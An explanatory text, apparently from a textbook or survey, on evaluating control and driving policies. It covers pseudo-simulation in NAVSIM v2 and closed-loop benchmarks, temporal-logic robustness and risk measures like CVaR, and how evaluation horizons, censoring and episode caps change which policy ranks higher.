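NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM as open loop because the planner still decides only once.

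*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second decision in NAVSIM v2. Before testing, software reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D. It then renders what the cameras would have recorded from about a dozen positions around the point the human driver reached after 4 seconds. These positions are 0.5 m apart sideways, up to 2 m on either side, and 5 m apart along the road.

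In the first stage, the planner receives the real images, and the simulated car follows its path for 4 seconds. This gives a score s₁ and an end point. In the second stage, the planner makes a new 4-second plan from each rendered position, and each plan gets a score. The final score is s₁ × s₂, where s₂ is a weighted average of the second-stage scores. Positions closer to the first-stage end point count more, with a weight proportional to exp(−d²/0.2) at distance d.

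If d is in metres, a position half a metre from the end point counts 29 per cent as much as one at the end point, and a position a metre away counts less than 1 per cent as much. Suppose a planner scores 0.9 in the first stage and ends exactly on one of the prepared positions. In the second stage, it scores 0.9 from that position and from the one half a metre to the left, but it drives off the road and scores 0 from the one half a metre to the right. Then s₂ is about 0.74 and the final score is 0.66, whereas a single-stage test would have given 0.9.

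Cao and colleagues checked the method against 8-second closed-loop runs of 83 planners in nuPlan. Average distance from the human's path and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. Single-stage tests that simulated the plan's consequences reached a correlation of 0.83 at both 4 and 8 seconds, so extending a single plan brought no clear benefit. The two-stage test, which divides the 8 seconds between two decisions, reached 0.89. Most of the improvement over distance measures therefore came from scoring consequences rather than from adding the second decision. The two-stage test also needs only 13 calls to the planner per scenario, compared with 80 in closed loop, although preparing each scene takes one to two hours of computing.

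The 83 planners are variants of five designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 unrelated planners would. They also received exact positions rather than camera images, so the comparison did not test the rendered views.

Cao and colleagues tested those views separately, with a planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on the real first-stage images, 61.0 on rendered versions of them and 44.2 in the second stage. Rendering itself therefore cost little, and most of the loss appeared when the planner had to start away from the human's path. This is reassuring, because *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) names unfamiliar sensor images as one of two causes of poor closed-loop driving. (The other is that imitation learning gives a planner no feedback on the results of its actions.)

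The second stage can also separate planners that look equal in the first. On the public leaderboard, Latent TransFuser and NavFormer both scored 96.2 for avoiding at-fault collisions in the first stage, but 77.7 and 85.7 respectively in the second.

Pseudo-simulation is still not closed-loop evaluation. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that the rendered views all lie near the human's path and that the planner never receives a view its own plan produced. Two 4-second plans also can't reveal a drift that takes a minute to cause trouble. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their score predicts driving on real roads.

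### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA, a simulator with game-engine graphics. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42.

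Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published open-loop results with Bench2Drive scores. Across seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) between distance from the human's path and Bench2Drive score, but the seven rows in their table give about −0.14. A negative correlation is the desired result, since it means that smaller errors go with better driving. But a rough 95 per cent interval around −0.14 runs from −0.81 to 0.68, so the data are compatible with no relationship and with a strong one in either direction. Cao and colleagues' results for 83 planners are much better evidence against distance measures.

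Across eight planners, the study found a rank correlation of 0.90 for PDMS (p = 0.002), with a rough interval from 0.55 to 0.98. This is good evidence of a positive relationship, but the true correlation could be much weaker than 0.90. The two coefficients aren't directly comparable, because only three planners appear in both samples and the Bench2Drive scores follow different rules. Hydra-NeXt, for example, has a driving score of 65.89 in the first sample and 73.86 in the second.

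Yang and colleagues list three more planners with both PDMS and Bench2Drive scores. One of them, EvaDrive, has a PDMS of 94.9, higher than any of the eight, but a driving score of only 64.96. Adding all three lowers the rank correlation to about 0.63, which shows how easily a few planners can change a coefficient based on eight. The lower figure is not necessarily more accurate, because Wang and colleagues excluded planners whose configurations differed between the benchmarks, and the configurations of some of these three may have differed.

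Even among the original eight, three of the 28 pairs change order between the two benchmarks. Two of these pairs involve SafeDrive, which ranks third on PDMS and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute its fall to excessive caution, since it had the best collision-related scores and Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, because they scored these eight planners under rules that report slow driving separately from the driving score, and SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it. Chance may explain part of the fall, since repeated runs of the same planner can differ by about 5 points on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive trails those two planners by 7 and 9 points.

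Of the parts of PDMS, progress had the strongest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83, and avoiding at-fault collisions had the weakest, at 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, which is too little variation to predict much, so the low correlation doesn't mean that collisions matter less.

### Better forecasts do not always improve driving

Many driving systems use one component to forecast the motion of other road users and another to plan the car's path. Forecasting has its own open-loop benchmarks, and on one leaderboard only 8 cm of error separates the top 20 entries. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether such small differences affect driving. They combined several forecasting models with two planners and ran them on 50 nuPlan scenes with close interactions, using replayed traffic.

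One of the models, MTR, has 65 million parameters, and a reduced version has 86 per cent fewer. On test data from the same sources as the training data, the average error of the best of six forecasts was 0.60 m for the full model and 0.64 m for the small one. With a planner that uses only the most likely forecast, both scored 0.697 on nuPlan's closed-loop scale, which here runs from 0 to 1. With a planner that prepares for several possible futures, the small model scored 0.850 against the full model's 0.818, and the car collided in one scene instead of four. A difference of three scenes is too small to show that the small model is safer, but the full model's extra accuracy didn't visibly improve the driving.

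Accuracy still matters when the differences are large. Both planners did best when they received the other vehicles' true future motion, and the second did worst with crude forecasts that extended each vehicle's current motion. The first planner was more sensitive to whether forecasts stayed consistent from one moment to the next. Forecasts from another model, AutoBot, changed so much that the planner kept revising its path. The planner scored 0.585 with AutoBot and 0.697 with the crude forecasts, even though their average error was several times larger than AutoBot's. Standard forecasting benchmarks use only one forecast per scene, so they can't detect this problem.

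### When an open-loop test can stand in for a closed-loop one

An open-loop score is the most useful substitute for a closed-loop score when it is calculated by simulating the consequences of each plan and the planners differ widely. Even the correlation of 0.89 in Cao and colleagues' comparison leaves about a fifth of the variation in closed-loop scores unexplained. That hardly affects a decision to discard planners that keep leaving the road, but it matters a great deal when comparing two good planners whose scores are a point apart. Yang and colleagues report that NAVSIM scores now cluster so closely that small differences are hard to distinguish from random variation.

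Open-loop scores are also more useful for comparing versions of one planner than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, that found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but not across families. A smaller result from nuPlan is consistent with this. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained the Urban Driver planner only on data from Las Vegas and tested it in four cities. Its open-loop scores were 91 in Las Vegas, 57 in Boston, 41 in Pittsburgh and 28 in Singapore. Its closed-loop scores with replayed traffic were 57, 49, 39 and 23, respectively. Both tests ranked the cities in the same order, but the open-loop test greatly exaggerated Las Vegas's lead.

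Open-loop scores become unreliable for these uses once developers tune a planner to them, as PDM-Hybrid's unused waypoints demonstrate. Safety decisions still require closed-loop runs because, according to *LaWanle*, tests of safety-critical events have found that strong open-loop performance does not carry over. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends combining at least one score based on real recordings with one reactive closed-loop test.

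A developer can save money by running the open-loop test first and the closed-loop test only on the planners that pass. A few of the rejected planners are also worth running in closed loop, because a filter based on nuPlan's open-loop score would have rejected PDM-Closed.

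## Turning a trajectory into a score or a verdict

In nuPlan, a car that leaves the road scores 0 for the whole scenario. If the score were a sum over moments, the car would keep the credit for its good driving. Choosing a trajectory metric therefore means choosing what counts as acceptable behaviour. It also affects how hard the score is to calculate.

### Sums of step scores

The easiest metrics to calculate add up a separate score for each step:

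f_traj(τ) = Σₜ f_step(sₜ, aₜ)

Fuel use, travel time and the number of advisory changes all have this form. *Policy Validation* points out that f_step then plays the same role as the reward in a Markov decision process, so the recursion for the value function also gives the metric's expected value.

The collision probability fits this form because a collision in the textbook problem can happen only at one instant. If two vehicles could overlap for three seconds, a score of 1 per second would add up to 3 for a single crash, and the average would no longer be a probability. One remedy is to end the run at the first contact.

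Many requirements don't fit a score that sums or averages rewards for individual steps. A nurse has to check a patient's identity before giving a drug, but one point for the check and one for the drug add up to two in either order. A point for delivering a parcel is worth the same before and after the deadline, unless the state includes the time. Two aircraft can have a large average separation even if they nearly collide once.

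A policy can also exceed a limit on the total while keeping every step within its own limit. Suppose a treatment consists of ten doses, with a limit of 10 units per dose and 80 units overall, and a policy gives 9 units every time. Each dose is within the per-dose limit, but the total comes to 90. The policy breaks the overall limit at the ninth dose, which takes the total from 72 to 81.

The total dose is a sum, so dynamic programming can compute its average, but the average doesn't show how often the total exceeds the 80-unit limit. If half the patients receive 60 units and half receive 90, the average is 75, which is within the limit even though half the patients exceed it.

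### Adding a running total to the state

The evaluator can solve this problem by adding the total so far, c, to the state. After a dose a, the new total is c + a. The step score is then

f_step = 1 if c ≤ 80 and c + a > 80, and 0 otherwise

The total can cross the limit only once, so these scores add up to 1 for a course of treatment that breaks the limit and 0 for any other. Their expected sum is the probability of a violation, and the usual recursion can compute it. With two doses of 9 left, for example, that probability is 1 for a patient whose total is already 72 and 0 for a medically identical patient whose total is 60. The policy can still choose doses from the medical state alone while the evaluator tracks the total.

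Adding c to the state multiplies the number of states. If doses are whole numbers, c needs 82 values (0 to 80, and "over"), so there are 82 times as many states. Other metrics need different additions, such as the smallest separation so far for a closest approach, or a yes-or-no entry for whether the identity check has happened. A limit on the dose in any 24-hour period requires even more states, because old doses drop out of the total and the state has to record the size and time of each recent one.

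Adding history to the state is practical only when a short summary of the past is enough to compute the metric. If the state held the entire history, every metric could be computed step by step, but there would be as many states as partial trajectories, which already number in the billions in the 20-second collision example. When no short summary is enough, the evaluator can run the policy many times and apply the metric to each finished trajectory.

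### Signal temporal logic

Temporal logic offers a standard way to write requirements about order and time. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a version for quantities that vary over time, such as speed or separation, and Corso and colleagues describe it as widely used in safety validation. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "the separation is at least 50 m". "Not", "and" and "or" combine them, and three operators place them in time:

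- "Always p", from a to b seconds: p holds at every moment of that interval.
- "Eventually p", from a to b seconds: p holds at one or more moments of that interval.
- "p until q", from a to b seconds: q becomes true at some moment of that interval, and p holds from the start until then.

The intervals count from the moment the statement is evaluated. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. A rule for a ventilator could require it to stay on until the patient breathes unaided, and require the patient to do so within 48 hours. Definitions of "until" vary, and *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) notes that some do not require the event after "until" to happen at all.

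Operators can also be nested, as in "always, if a trigger occurs, a countermeasure follows". Most industrial specifications have this form, according to Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*.

STL has no operator that adds up values from different moments, so to express the limit on the total dose, we have to record the running total as well. The rule is then "always, the total is at most 80".

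### Robustness

A yes-or-no verdict treats a separation of 51 m the same as one of 500 m. Robustness replaces the verdict with a margin, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. The definition, which *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives in its usual form, follows the structure of the rule:

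- "x is at least c" has margin x − c, and "x is at most c" has margin c − x.
- "Not" changes the sign of the margin.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin over its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose an aircraft records separations of 400, 180, 60, 90 and 250 m, one second apart, and the rule is "always at least 50 m". The margins at the five readings are 350, 130, 10, 40 and 200 m. The robustness is the smallest margin, 10 m, and because it is positive, the trajectory satisfies the rule.

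"Until" combines the two operations. For example, a rule might require the separation to stay at least 50 m until it reaches at least 200 m, at some point between 2 and 4 seconds after the start. For each possible end point, the margin is the smaller of the 200 m margin at that point and the worst 50 m margin before it. This gives −140 at 2 seconds, −110 at 3 seconds and 10 at 4 seconds. The robustness is the largest of these, again 10.

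The margin also shows how much measurement error the verdict can tolerate. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restate an earlier result that the verdict stays the same as long as the measured quantities change by less than the robustness at every moment. In the example, sensor errors below 10 m can't turn the pass into a failure. But the result applies only to the recorded moments. With one reading per second, the aircraft could have come closer than 50 m between the readings of 60 and 90 m without the recording showing it.

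Robustness also helps find failures. A search program can vary the weather or the other aircraft's path in whatever direction lowers the margin, until the margin becomes negative. Pass/fail verdicts would give it no guidance until it happened to hit a failure.

### Where robustness misleads

Margins in different units are hard to combine. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must be moving faster than 20 km/h whenever its engine exceeds 4,000 revolutions per minute. At each moment the margin is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 2,500 rpm and 15 km/h, these are 1,500 and −5, so the margin is 1,500. No realistic change in speed would alter it, so it can't guide a search on speed. If the engineers measured revolutions per hour instead, the margin at that moment would be 90,000.

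Rescaling can introduce its own errors. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a car must either stay below 50 for the first 10 seconds or exceed 2,700 rpm within 30 seconds. Its top speed is 5 and its highest engine speed is 1,000 rpm, so the margins are 45 and −1,700, and the robustness is the larger of the two, 45. Dividing by 2,100, the largest possible rpm margin, would give about 0.02, as if the car had barely passed. The paper instead compares the robustness with the range of the margin that determined it. Here that is the speed margin, which can't exceed 50, so 45 is nearly the best possible result.

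Normalising requires knowing the range of every variable, and Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know these ranges in advance. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Their algorithm repeatedly chooses one part of the rule to try to violate, based on how much progress it has made on each part. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference.

Even in the same unit, equal margins can leave very different amounts of time before a violation. Suppose a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The robustness at any moment is then the larger of the horizontal separation minus 500 feet and the vertical separation minus 100 feet. Two aircraft 600 feet apart at the same altitude have a margin of 100 feet, as do two aircraft with one 200 feet directly above the other. The margin lasts an eighth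 of a second if the first pair is closing head on at 800 feet per second, but about six seconds if the second pair is closing vertically at about 16 feet per second.

This form of robustness also does not measure how close a trajectory came to missing a deadline. Suppose a monitor records a patient's oxygen saturation once a minute, and at least one reading in the first 10 minutes must be 90 per cent or higher. One patient's readings are 95 per cent from the second minute onward. Another patient's readings stay below 90 per cent until the 10-minute reading, which is 95. Both have a margin of 5, but the second would have failed if the rise had come one minute later. Donzé and Maler therefore define a separate measure, time robustness, which is how far events can shift earlier or later without changing the verdict.

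Finally, the margin for "always" depends only on the single worst moment. An aircraft that spends one second at 60 m and one that spends a minute there have the same robustness of 10. If the length of exposure matters, the evaluator needs a second metric or an STL variant that averages over time.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property requires that a certain bad event never happen, and a liveness property requires that a certain good event eventually happen. In testing, a recording can show that a safety property was violated but not that a liveness property was.

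A single reading of 40 m proves a violation of "always at least 50 m", since nothing that happens later can undo it. But if a delivery robot must eventually return to its charger, with no deadline, a recording in which it hasn't returned after an hour, or even a week, doesn't prove a violation, because it could still return later. Corso and colleagues note that showing a violation of a liveness requirement like this one takes a formal argument, such as a proof that the robot is in a loop it can't leave.

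For confirmation, the situation is reversed. One successful return confirms "eventually", but no finite recording can confirm an "always" that has no end.

Adding a deadline makes an "eventually" requirement testable. If the robot must return within 30 minutes, a 30-minute recording shows whether it did. Strictly speaking, the requirement is then a safety property whose bad event is the deadline passing without a return.

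Software that checks finite recordings needs a convention for rules without a time limit. Bartocci and colleagues adopt one in which "eventually" is false if the event hasn't happened by the end of the recording, and "always" is true if no violation has occurred by then. The verdict can therefore depend on when the evaluator stopped recording. If the rule is that a robot must eventually return, a robot that returns after 61 minutes fails a 60-minute test but passes a 90-minute one. Other conventions add a third verdict, "unknown", for recordings whose continuation could either satisfy or violate the rule.

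### The horizon of a formula

When every temporal operator in a formula has a time limit, the formula determines how long a recording must be to guarantee a verdict. A comparison needs only the current moment. "Not" leaves the required length unchanged, while "and" and "or" need the longer of the lengths their two parts require. "Always" and "eventually" need the time to the end of their interval plus the length the inner statement requires.

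Checking the rule "always during 60 seconds, a progress report arrives within 10 seconds" requires a 70-second trajectory. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) explains that the inner statement may have to be checked as late as the last moment of the outer interval. Here, the inner statement is that a report arrives within 10 seconds, so a check at 60 seconds must allow for a report as late as 70. If a second rule requires the system to finish within 100 seconds, checking both requires a 100-second trajectory.

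*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) counts the horizon in samples instead of seconds. With one reading per second, checking the 70-second rule requires 71 readings, including the one at time zero.

A failing verdict can come much sooner. If no report arrives in the first 10 seconds, the rule is already broken, whatever happens in the other 60 seconds. A 15-second test could therefore show that the rule was broken, but never that it was kept for the whole period.

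*Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) uses this to stop simulations early. As a run proceeds, the method tracks the lowest and highest robustness the run could still end with. After the first three separations in the earlier example, 400, 180 and 60 m, the final robustness can't exceed 10, and it can't fall below −50 because a separation can't be negative. If the third reading had been 40 m, the range would have been −50 to −10, and the run could have stopped there as a certain failure.

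Stopping runs early saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time in most of the experiments, and the extra computation added less than 1 per cent. But a run that stops early has only a range for its robustness, so an evaluator who wants to average the margins has to let each run finish.

Running a policy for the length of a formula's horizon guarantees a verdict only on that formula, and an evaluator may have other reasons to run the policy for longer.

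### From many trajectories to one number

The mean is the usual summary of a policy's scores over many trajectories, and the failure probability is a special case of it. Policy Validation also lists the variance, the fifth percentile and the mean of the values below the fifth percentile.

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, apply such summaries to robustness values, with a small racing car and an underwater vehicle as test cases. They argue that the average can hide what happens in the worst runs. Their alternatives include value at risk (a percentile) and conditional value at risk (CVaR, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes).

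Suppose two collision-avoidance policies have these margins under "always at least 50 m":

- Policy A has a margin of 30 m in half of its encounters and 50 m in the other half.
- Policy B has a margin of 43 m in 96 per cent of its encounters and −32 m in the remaining 4 per cent.

| Summary of the margins | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 m | 40 m |
| Standard deviation | 10 m | 14.7 m |
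| Failure probability | 0% | 4% |
| Fifth percentile | 30 m | 43 m |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 30 m | −17 m |

The means are identical because B's slightly better margins in ordinary encounters make up for its failures. The fifth percentile even favours B, since the failures make up only 4 per cent of encounters and so lie just beyond it. CVaR includes them: the worst 5 per cent consists of four parts at −32 and one part at 43, which average −17. (The textbook's version, the mean of the values below the fifth percentile, would be −32 for B. For A there would be no values to average.)

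CVaR depends on the share of worst encounters it averages over. Over the worst half, A averages 30 m and B averages 37 m, so B ranks higher. The ranking reverses at a share of about 23 per cent. Someone who cares about rare collisions should choose a small share before seeing the results.

The failure probability doesn't have this problem, but it weights a 1 m violation the same as a direct hit. Reporting it with CVaR shows how often the policy fails and how bad its worst outcomes are.

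The mean is also easier to calculate than the tail measures. An evaluator can average the means for each starting state to get the overall mean, but percentiles don't combine this way. If half of all encounters always end with a margin of 10 m and half with 50 m, the two fifth percentiles average 30 m, while the overall fifth percentile is 10 m. Including the smallest separation so far in the state solves this problem as well. Dynamic programming then gives the probability that the final margin is below any chosen level, and repeating this for many levels recovers the whole distribution.

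The summaries also differ in how well they carry over from a simulator to the real world. If every real margin is at most 5 m smaller than its simulated counterpart, the mean, the fifth percentile and CVaR each fall by at most 5 m. Cleaveland and colleagues derive limits of this kind from how far the real and simulated trajectories can diverge. The failure probability has no such limit. A policy with a margin of 4 m in every simulated encounter has a failure probability of zero, but losing 5 m in every encounter would raise it to 100 per cent.

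## How long the evaluation should run

All the scores in the previous section depend on where the trajectory stops, and moving that point can change which of two policies scores higher. Suppose policy A earns a reward of 1 per step, while policy B earns nothing for 20 steps and 1.5 per step after that. B might be a warehouse robot that maps the building before it moves any boxes.

| Steps scored | Policy A | Policy B |
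|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,470 |

The totals are equal when H = 1.5(H − 20), which gives H = 60. A has the higher total at shorter horizons, and B does at longer ones. Both totals are correct at every horizon, so measuring them more carefully can't settle which policy to use.

A discount factor has a similar effect. If the runs never end, A's total discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ). B's rewards start 20 steps late, so its total is 1.5γ^20/(1 − γ). B's total is higher when γ^20 exceeds 2/3, or γ exceeds about 0.98. With a discount factor of 0.95, A therefore scores higher, even though B earns more at every step from the 21st onwards.

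### Natural endings and delayed consequences

The evaluation horizon is easiest to choose when the task ends by itself, as an aircraft encounter does. If the warehouse robot works for only 40 steps in each building, A is the right choice, and B's advantage in longer runs doesn't matter.

But a task can have consequences after it ends. Suppose an operation kills 5 per cent of patients at once and leaves the survivors with a 2 per cent risk of death each year, while treatment with a drug carries a 4 per cent risk each year. After one year, 93 per cent of the surgical patients and 96 per cent of the drug patients are alive. After ten years, 78 per cent and 66 per cent are. The two survival curves cross after about two and a half years, so a one-year trial would favour the drug even for patients who could expect to live for decades.

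The horizon has to cover the delay between an action and its effects. The evaluator usually has to estimate this delay from knowledge of the system, such as how quickly a part wears out or a disease progresses. A temporal-logic rule also sets a minimum horizon, but only for checking whether a trajectory satisfies that rule.

### Discounting and the truncation bound

If a task has no end, the evaluator has to stop somewhere and needs to know how much of the score is missing. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R_max. Everything after the first H steps is then worth at most

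γ^H R_max + γ^(H+1) R_max + … = γ^H R_max / (1 − γ)

The truncation bound limits how much value an evaluation can miss by stopping after H steps. A run that earned the maximum reward R_max at every step would have a total discounted value of R_max/(1 − γ), and the rewards after step H can add at most a fraction γ^H of that total. With γ = 0.99, keeping this fraction to 1 per cent or less requires H to be at least ln 0.01 / ln 0.99 ≈ 458.2, so 459 steps. The same limit requires 44 steps with γ = 0.9 and 4,603 with γ = 0.999.

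At γ = 0.99, reducing the share of the maximum value that lies beyond the horizon from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes only 229 more steps. *Dual dynamic programming for stochastic programs over an infinite horizon* (2023) uses a similar formula to choose a planning horizon, which also grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Up to 37 per cent of the maximum value lies beyond 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, which people often treat as the effective horizon.

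The 1 per cent is a share of the maximum value, not of the tested policy's own value. A policy that earned nothing until step 460 would score zero in a 459-step evaluation, which would leave out all of its value.

Discounting is also often too weak to justify a short evaluation. NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments to pay for, discounts costs and health effects by 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a ten-year study can leave as much as 71 per cent of the discounted total uncounted, and a study would have to run for 134 years to reduce that maximum to 1 per cent.

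### Long-run averages

Without discounting, an evaluator can compare policies on a task with no end by their average reward per step. A's average is always 1, while B's average after H steps is 1.5 − 30/H, which is 1.4 after 300 steps and 1.49 after 3,000. B's slow start matters less as H grows, and the evaluator can stop once the average has settled. Leaving out the first 20 steps would give B an average of 1.5 immediately, but that is fair only if the policy will run for much longer than its start-up period.

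A score that has stopped changing may start to change again. B's average, for example, stays at zero for the first 20 steps. The long-run average is also useless for comparing machines that eventually break down for good, since it is zero for all of them. The useful comparison is how much each machine does in a realistic working life.

### Exposure and the risk of failure

For failures, the horizon should reflect exposure, meaning how much use the system will get. Suppose a system that is still working has the same probability p of failing in the next hour, however long it has already run. This probability is the hazard. The system survives one hour with probability 1 − p and H hours with probability (1 − p)^H, so the probability that it fails within H hours is

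1 − (1 − p)^H

With p = 0.0001 per hour, the risk is about 0.1 per cent over 10 hours, 9.5 per cent over 1,000 hours and 63 per cent over 10,000 hours. Multiplying p by H is close to the risk for short periods, but at 10,000 hours it gives 100 per cent.

A percentage of failed runs means little without the length of the runs. For example, system X might fail in 1 per cent of one-hour runs and system Y in 5 per cent of ten-hour runs. If X's hazard is constant, it would fail in 9.6 per cent of ten-hour runs, nearly twice as often as Y, despite its lower reported percentage.

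A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour. Unlike a probability, it can exceed 1, because a system can fail, restart and fail again within an hour. At a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of at least one failure in H hours is 1 − e^(−λH).

Short runs can sometimes be enough to estimate the risk over a long period of operation. Suppose a collision-avoidance policy fails to prevent a collision in one encounter out of 10,000, and aircraft have one encounter per 100 flight hours. That is one collision per million flight hours, so a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year can expect three collisions a year, with a 95 per cent probability of at least one. Rollouts of 40 seconds are enough for this estimate because each encounter starts afresh. They would miss a fault that builds up from one encounter to the next, such as a slow drift in a sensor.

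If the hazard varies over time, the probability of surviving H hours is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_H), where pₜ is the hazard in hour t. The next table compares a system whose faults mostly appear early with one that wears out.

| Hazard per hour | Failed within 100 hours | Constant-hazard forecast for 10,000 hours | True figure for 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for 100 hours, then 0.00001 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 18% |
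| 0.00001 for 100 hours, then 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

A 100-hour test ranks the second system far ahead, although it is much worse over 10,000 hours.

The overall hazard can also fall without any single run becoming safer. Suppose half of all runs take place in rain and fail with probability 0.1 each hour, while the other half never fail. In the first hour, 5 per cent of runs fail. If the hazard stayed at 5 per cent, over 99 per cent of runs would fail within 100 hours. The actual share of failed runs levels off at 50 per cent, because only the dry runs are left.

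### Runs that stop before they fail

Some runs stop early for reasons unrelated to the policy. Statisticians call such a run censored, which means its failure time is unknown but later than the time the run stopped.

Suppose an evaluator plans ten runs of 100 hours. One fails at 20 hours. Four more stop at 30 hours because another team needs the machines. Of the remaining five, one fails at 50 hours, one at 80, and three reach the end. Counting the four interrupted runs as successes gives a failure probability of 30 per cent, which is too low because some of them might have failed later. Leaving them out gives 50 per cent, which ignores the 30 hours each survived.

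The Kaplan–Meier method uses each run for as long as it lasted. At each failure, it calculates the share of runs still under observation that survived, and it multiplies these shares together. Here the estimated probability of surviving 100 hours is 9/10 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.54, so the estimated failure probability is 46 per cent. The estimates for all times form a survival curve. The method doesn't assume a constant hazard, but it can't extend the curve beyond the longest run.

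Treating stopped runs as censored assumes that stopping a run has nothing to do with its risk. If a safety driver takes over whenever a self-driving car is about to crash, censoring those runs removes the failures the test was meant to find. NICE warns of a similar problem in medical trials, where patients in the control group sometimes switch to the new treatment. Censoring those patients at the switch can easily bias the result, because they may differ from the patients who don't switch.

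### Time limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives, usually in short runs called episodes. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish between tasks where the time limit is part of the problem and tasks where it only helps training by providing more varied experience. Confusing the two can produce a policy that performs well only until the limit.

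Their simplest example has two states. In the first, the policy can wait, which earns nothing, or jump to the second state, which earns a reward of 1. Once in the second state, it cannot leave and receives a reward of −1 per step. If the run ends after T steps, the best policy waits until the last step and then jumps, for a total of 1. If the evaluator scored the same run for ten more steps, the total would be −9.

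Something similar happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When the policy's input included how many of the 300 steps remained, it learned to throw the robot forward just before the limit. This "photo finish" added distance, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued.

A time limit can also favour dangerous behaviour. In another of the paper's examples, a car is stuck in a queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue moves the car forward one place with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward one place with probability 0.8 but causes a crash with probability 0.1. If we assume that the car otherwise stays where it is, we can compare a policy that always queues with one that always overtakes. With a limit of 9 steps, the overtaking policy reaches the exit 13 per cent of the time and the queuing policy only 0.2 per cent. Without a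 limit, the queuing policy always reaches the exit eventually, while the overtaking policy crashes in 65 per cent of runs. The overtaking policy is more likely to reach the exit with a limit of 9 to 15 steps, and the queuing policy is more likely to reach it with a limit of 16 or more.

Standard training methods often assign a value of zero to everything after the time limit, as if the robot had fallen. For tasks without a real limit, Pardo and colleagues instead add the estimated value of the last state, discounted by the number of steps taken to reach it. With this change, a Hopper policy trained on episodes of 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

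An evaluator can use the same correction to shorten a test. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, stopping after 100 steps leaves up to 36.6 of discounted reward uncounted. Adding an estimate of the last state's value that is accurate to within 5 reduces the maximum error to about 1.8. The result depends on the quality of that estimate, which requires evidence about what happens after such states.

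### Episode caps in Atari comparisons

The Arcade Learning Environment, a set of more than 60 Atari games, shows how a time limit can distort comparisons between published results. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) proposed standard rules for testing on these games. Its experiments capped each game at 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, while many other researchers allowed 30 minutes. The paper did not study the effect of its cap.

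*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) argues that the difference between the two caps matters. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good policy never loses, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is about six times as high with the longer cap. The cap also hides differences between good policies. Three leading algorithms had almost identical scores on Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out.

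Toromanoff and colleagues then tested two algorithms, Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, with different caps. The scores below are medians over 58 games, on a scale where 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is the human world record.

| Algorithm | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2.35% | 2.61% | 2.83% |
| Rainbow-IQN | 2.61% | 2.81% | 3.13% |

Rainbow-IQN leads in every column, but its five-minute score is the same as Rainbow's 30-minute score. Someone who took those two scores from papers with different caps would see no difference between the algorithms. The ranking also isn't very secure. The lead is only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, repeated training on 14 of the games gave a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 points, and the full comparison used only one training run per algorithm.

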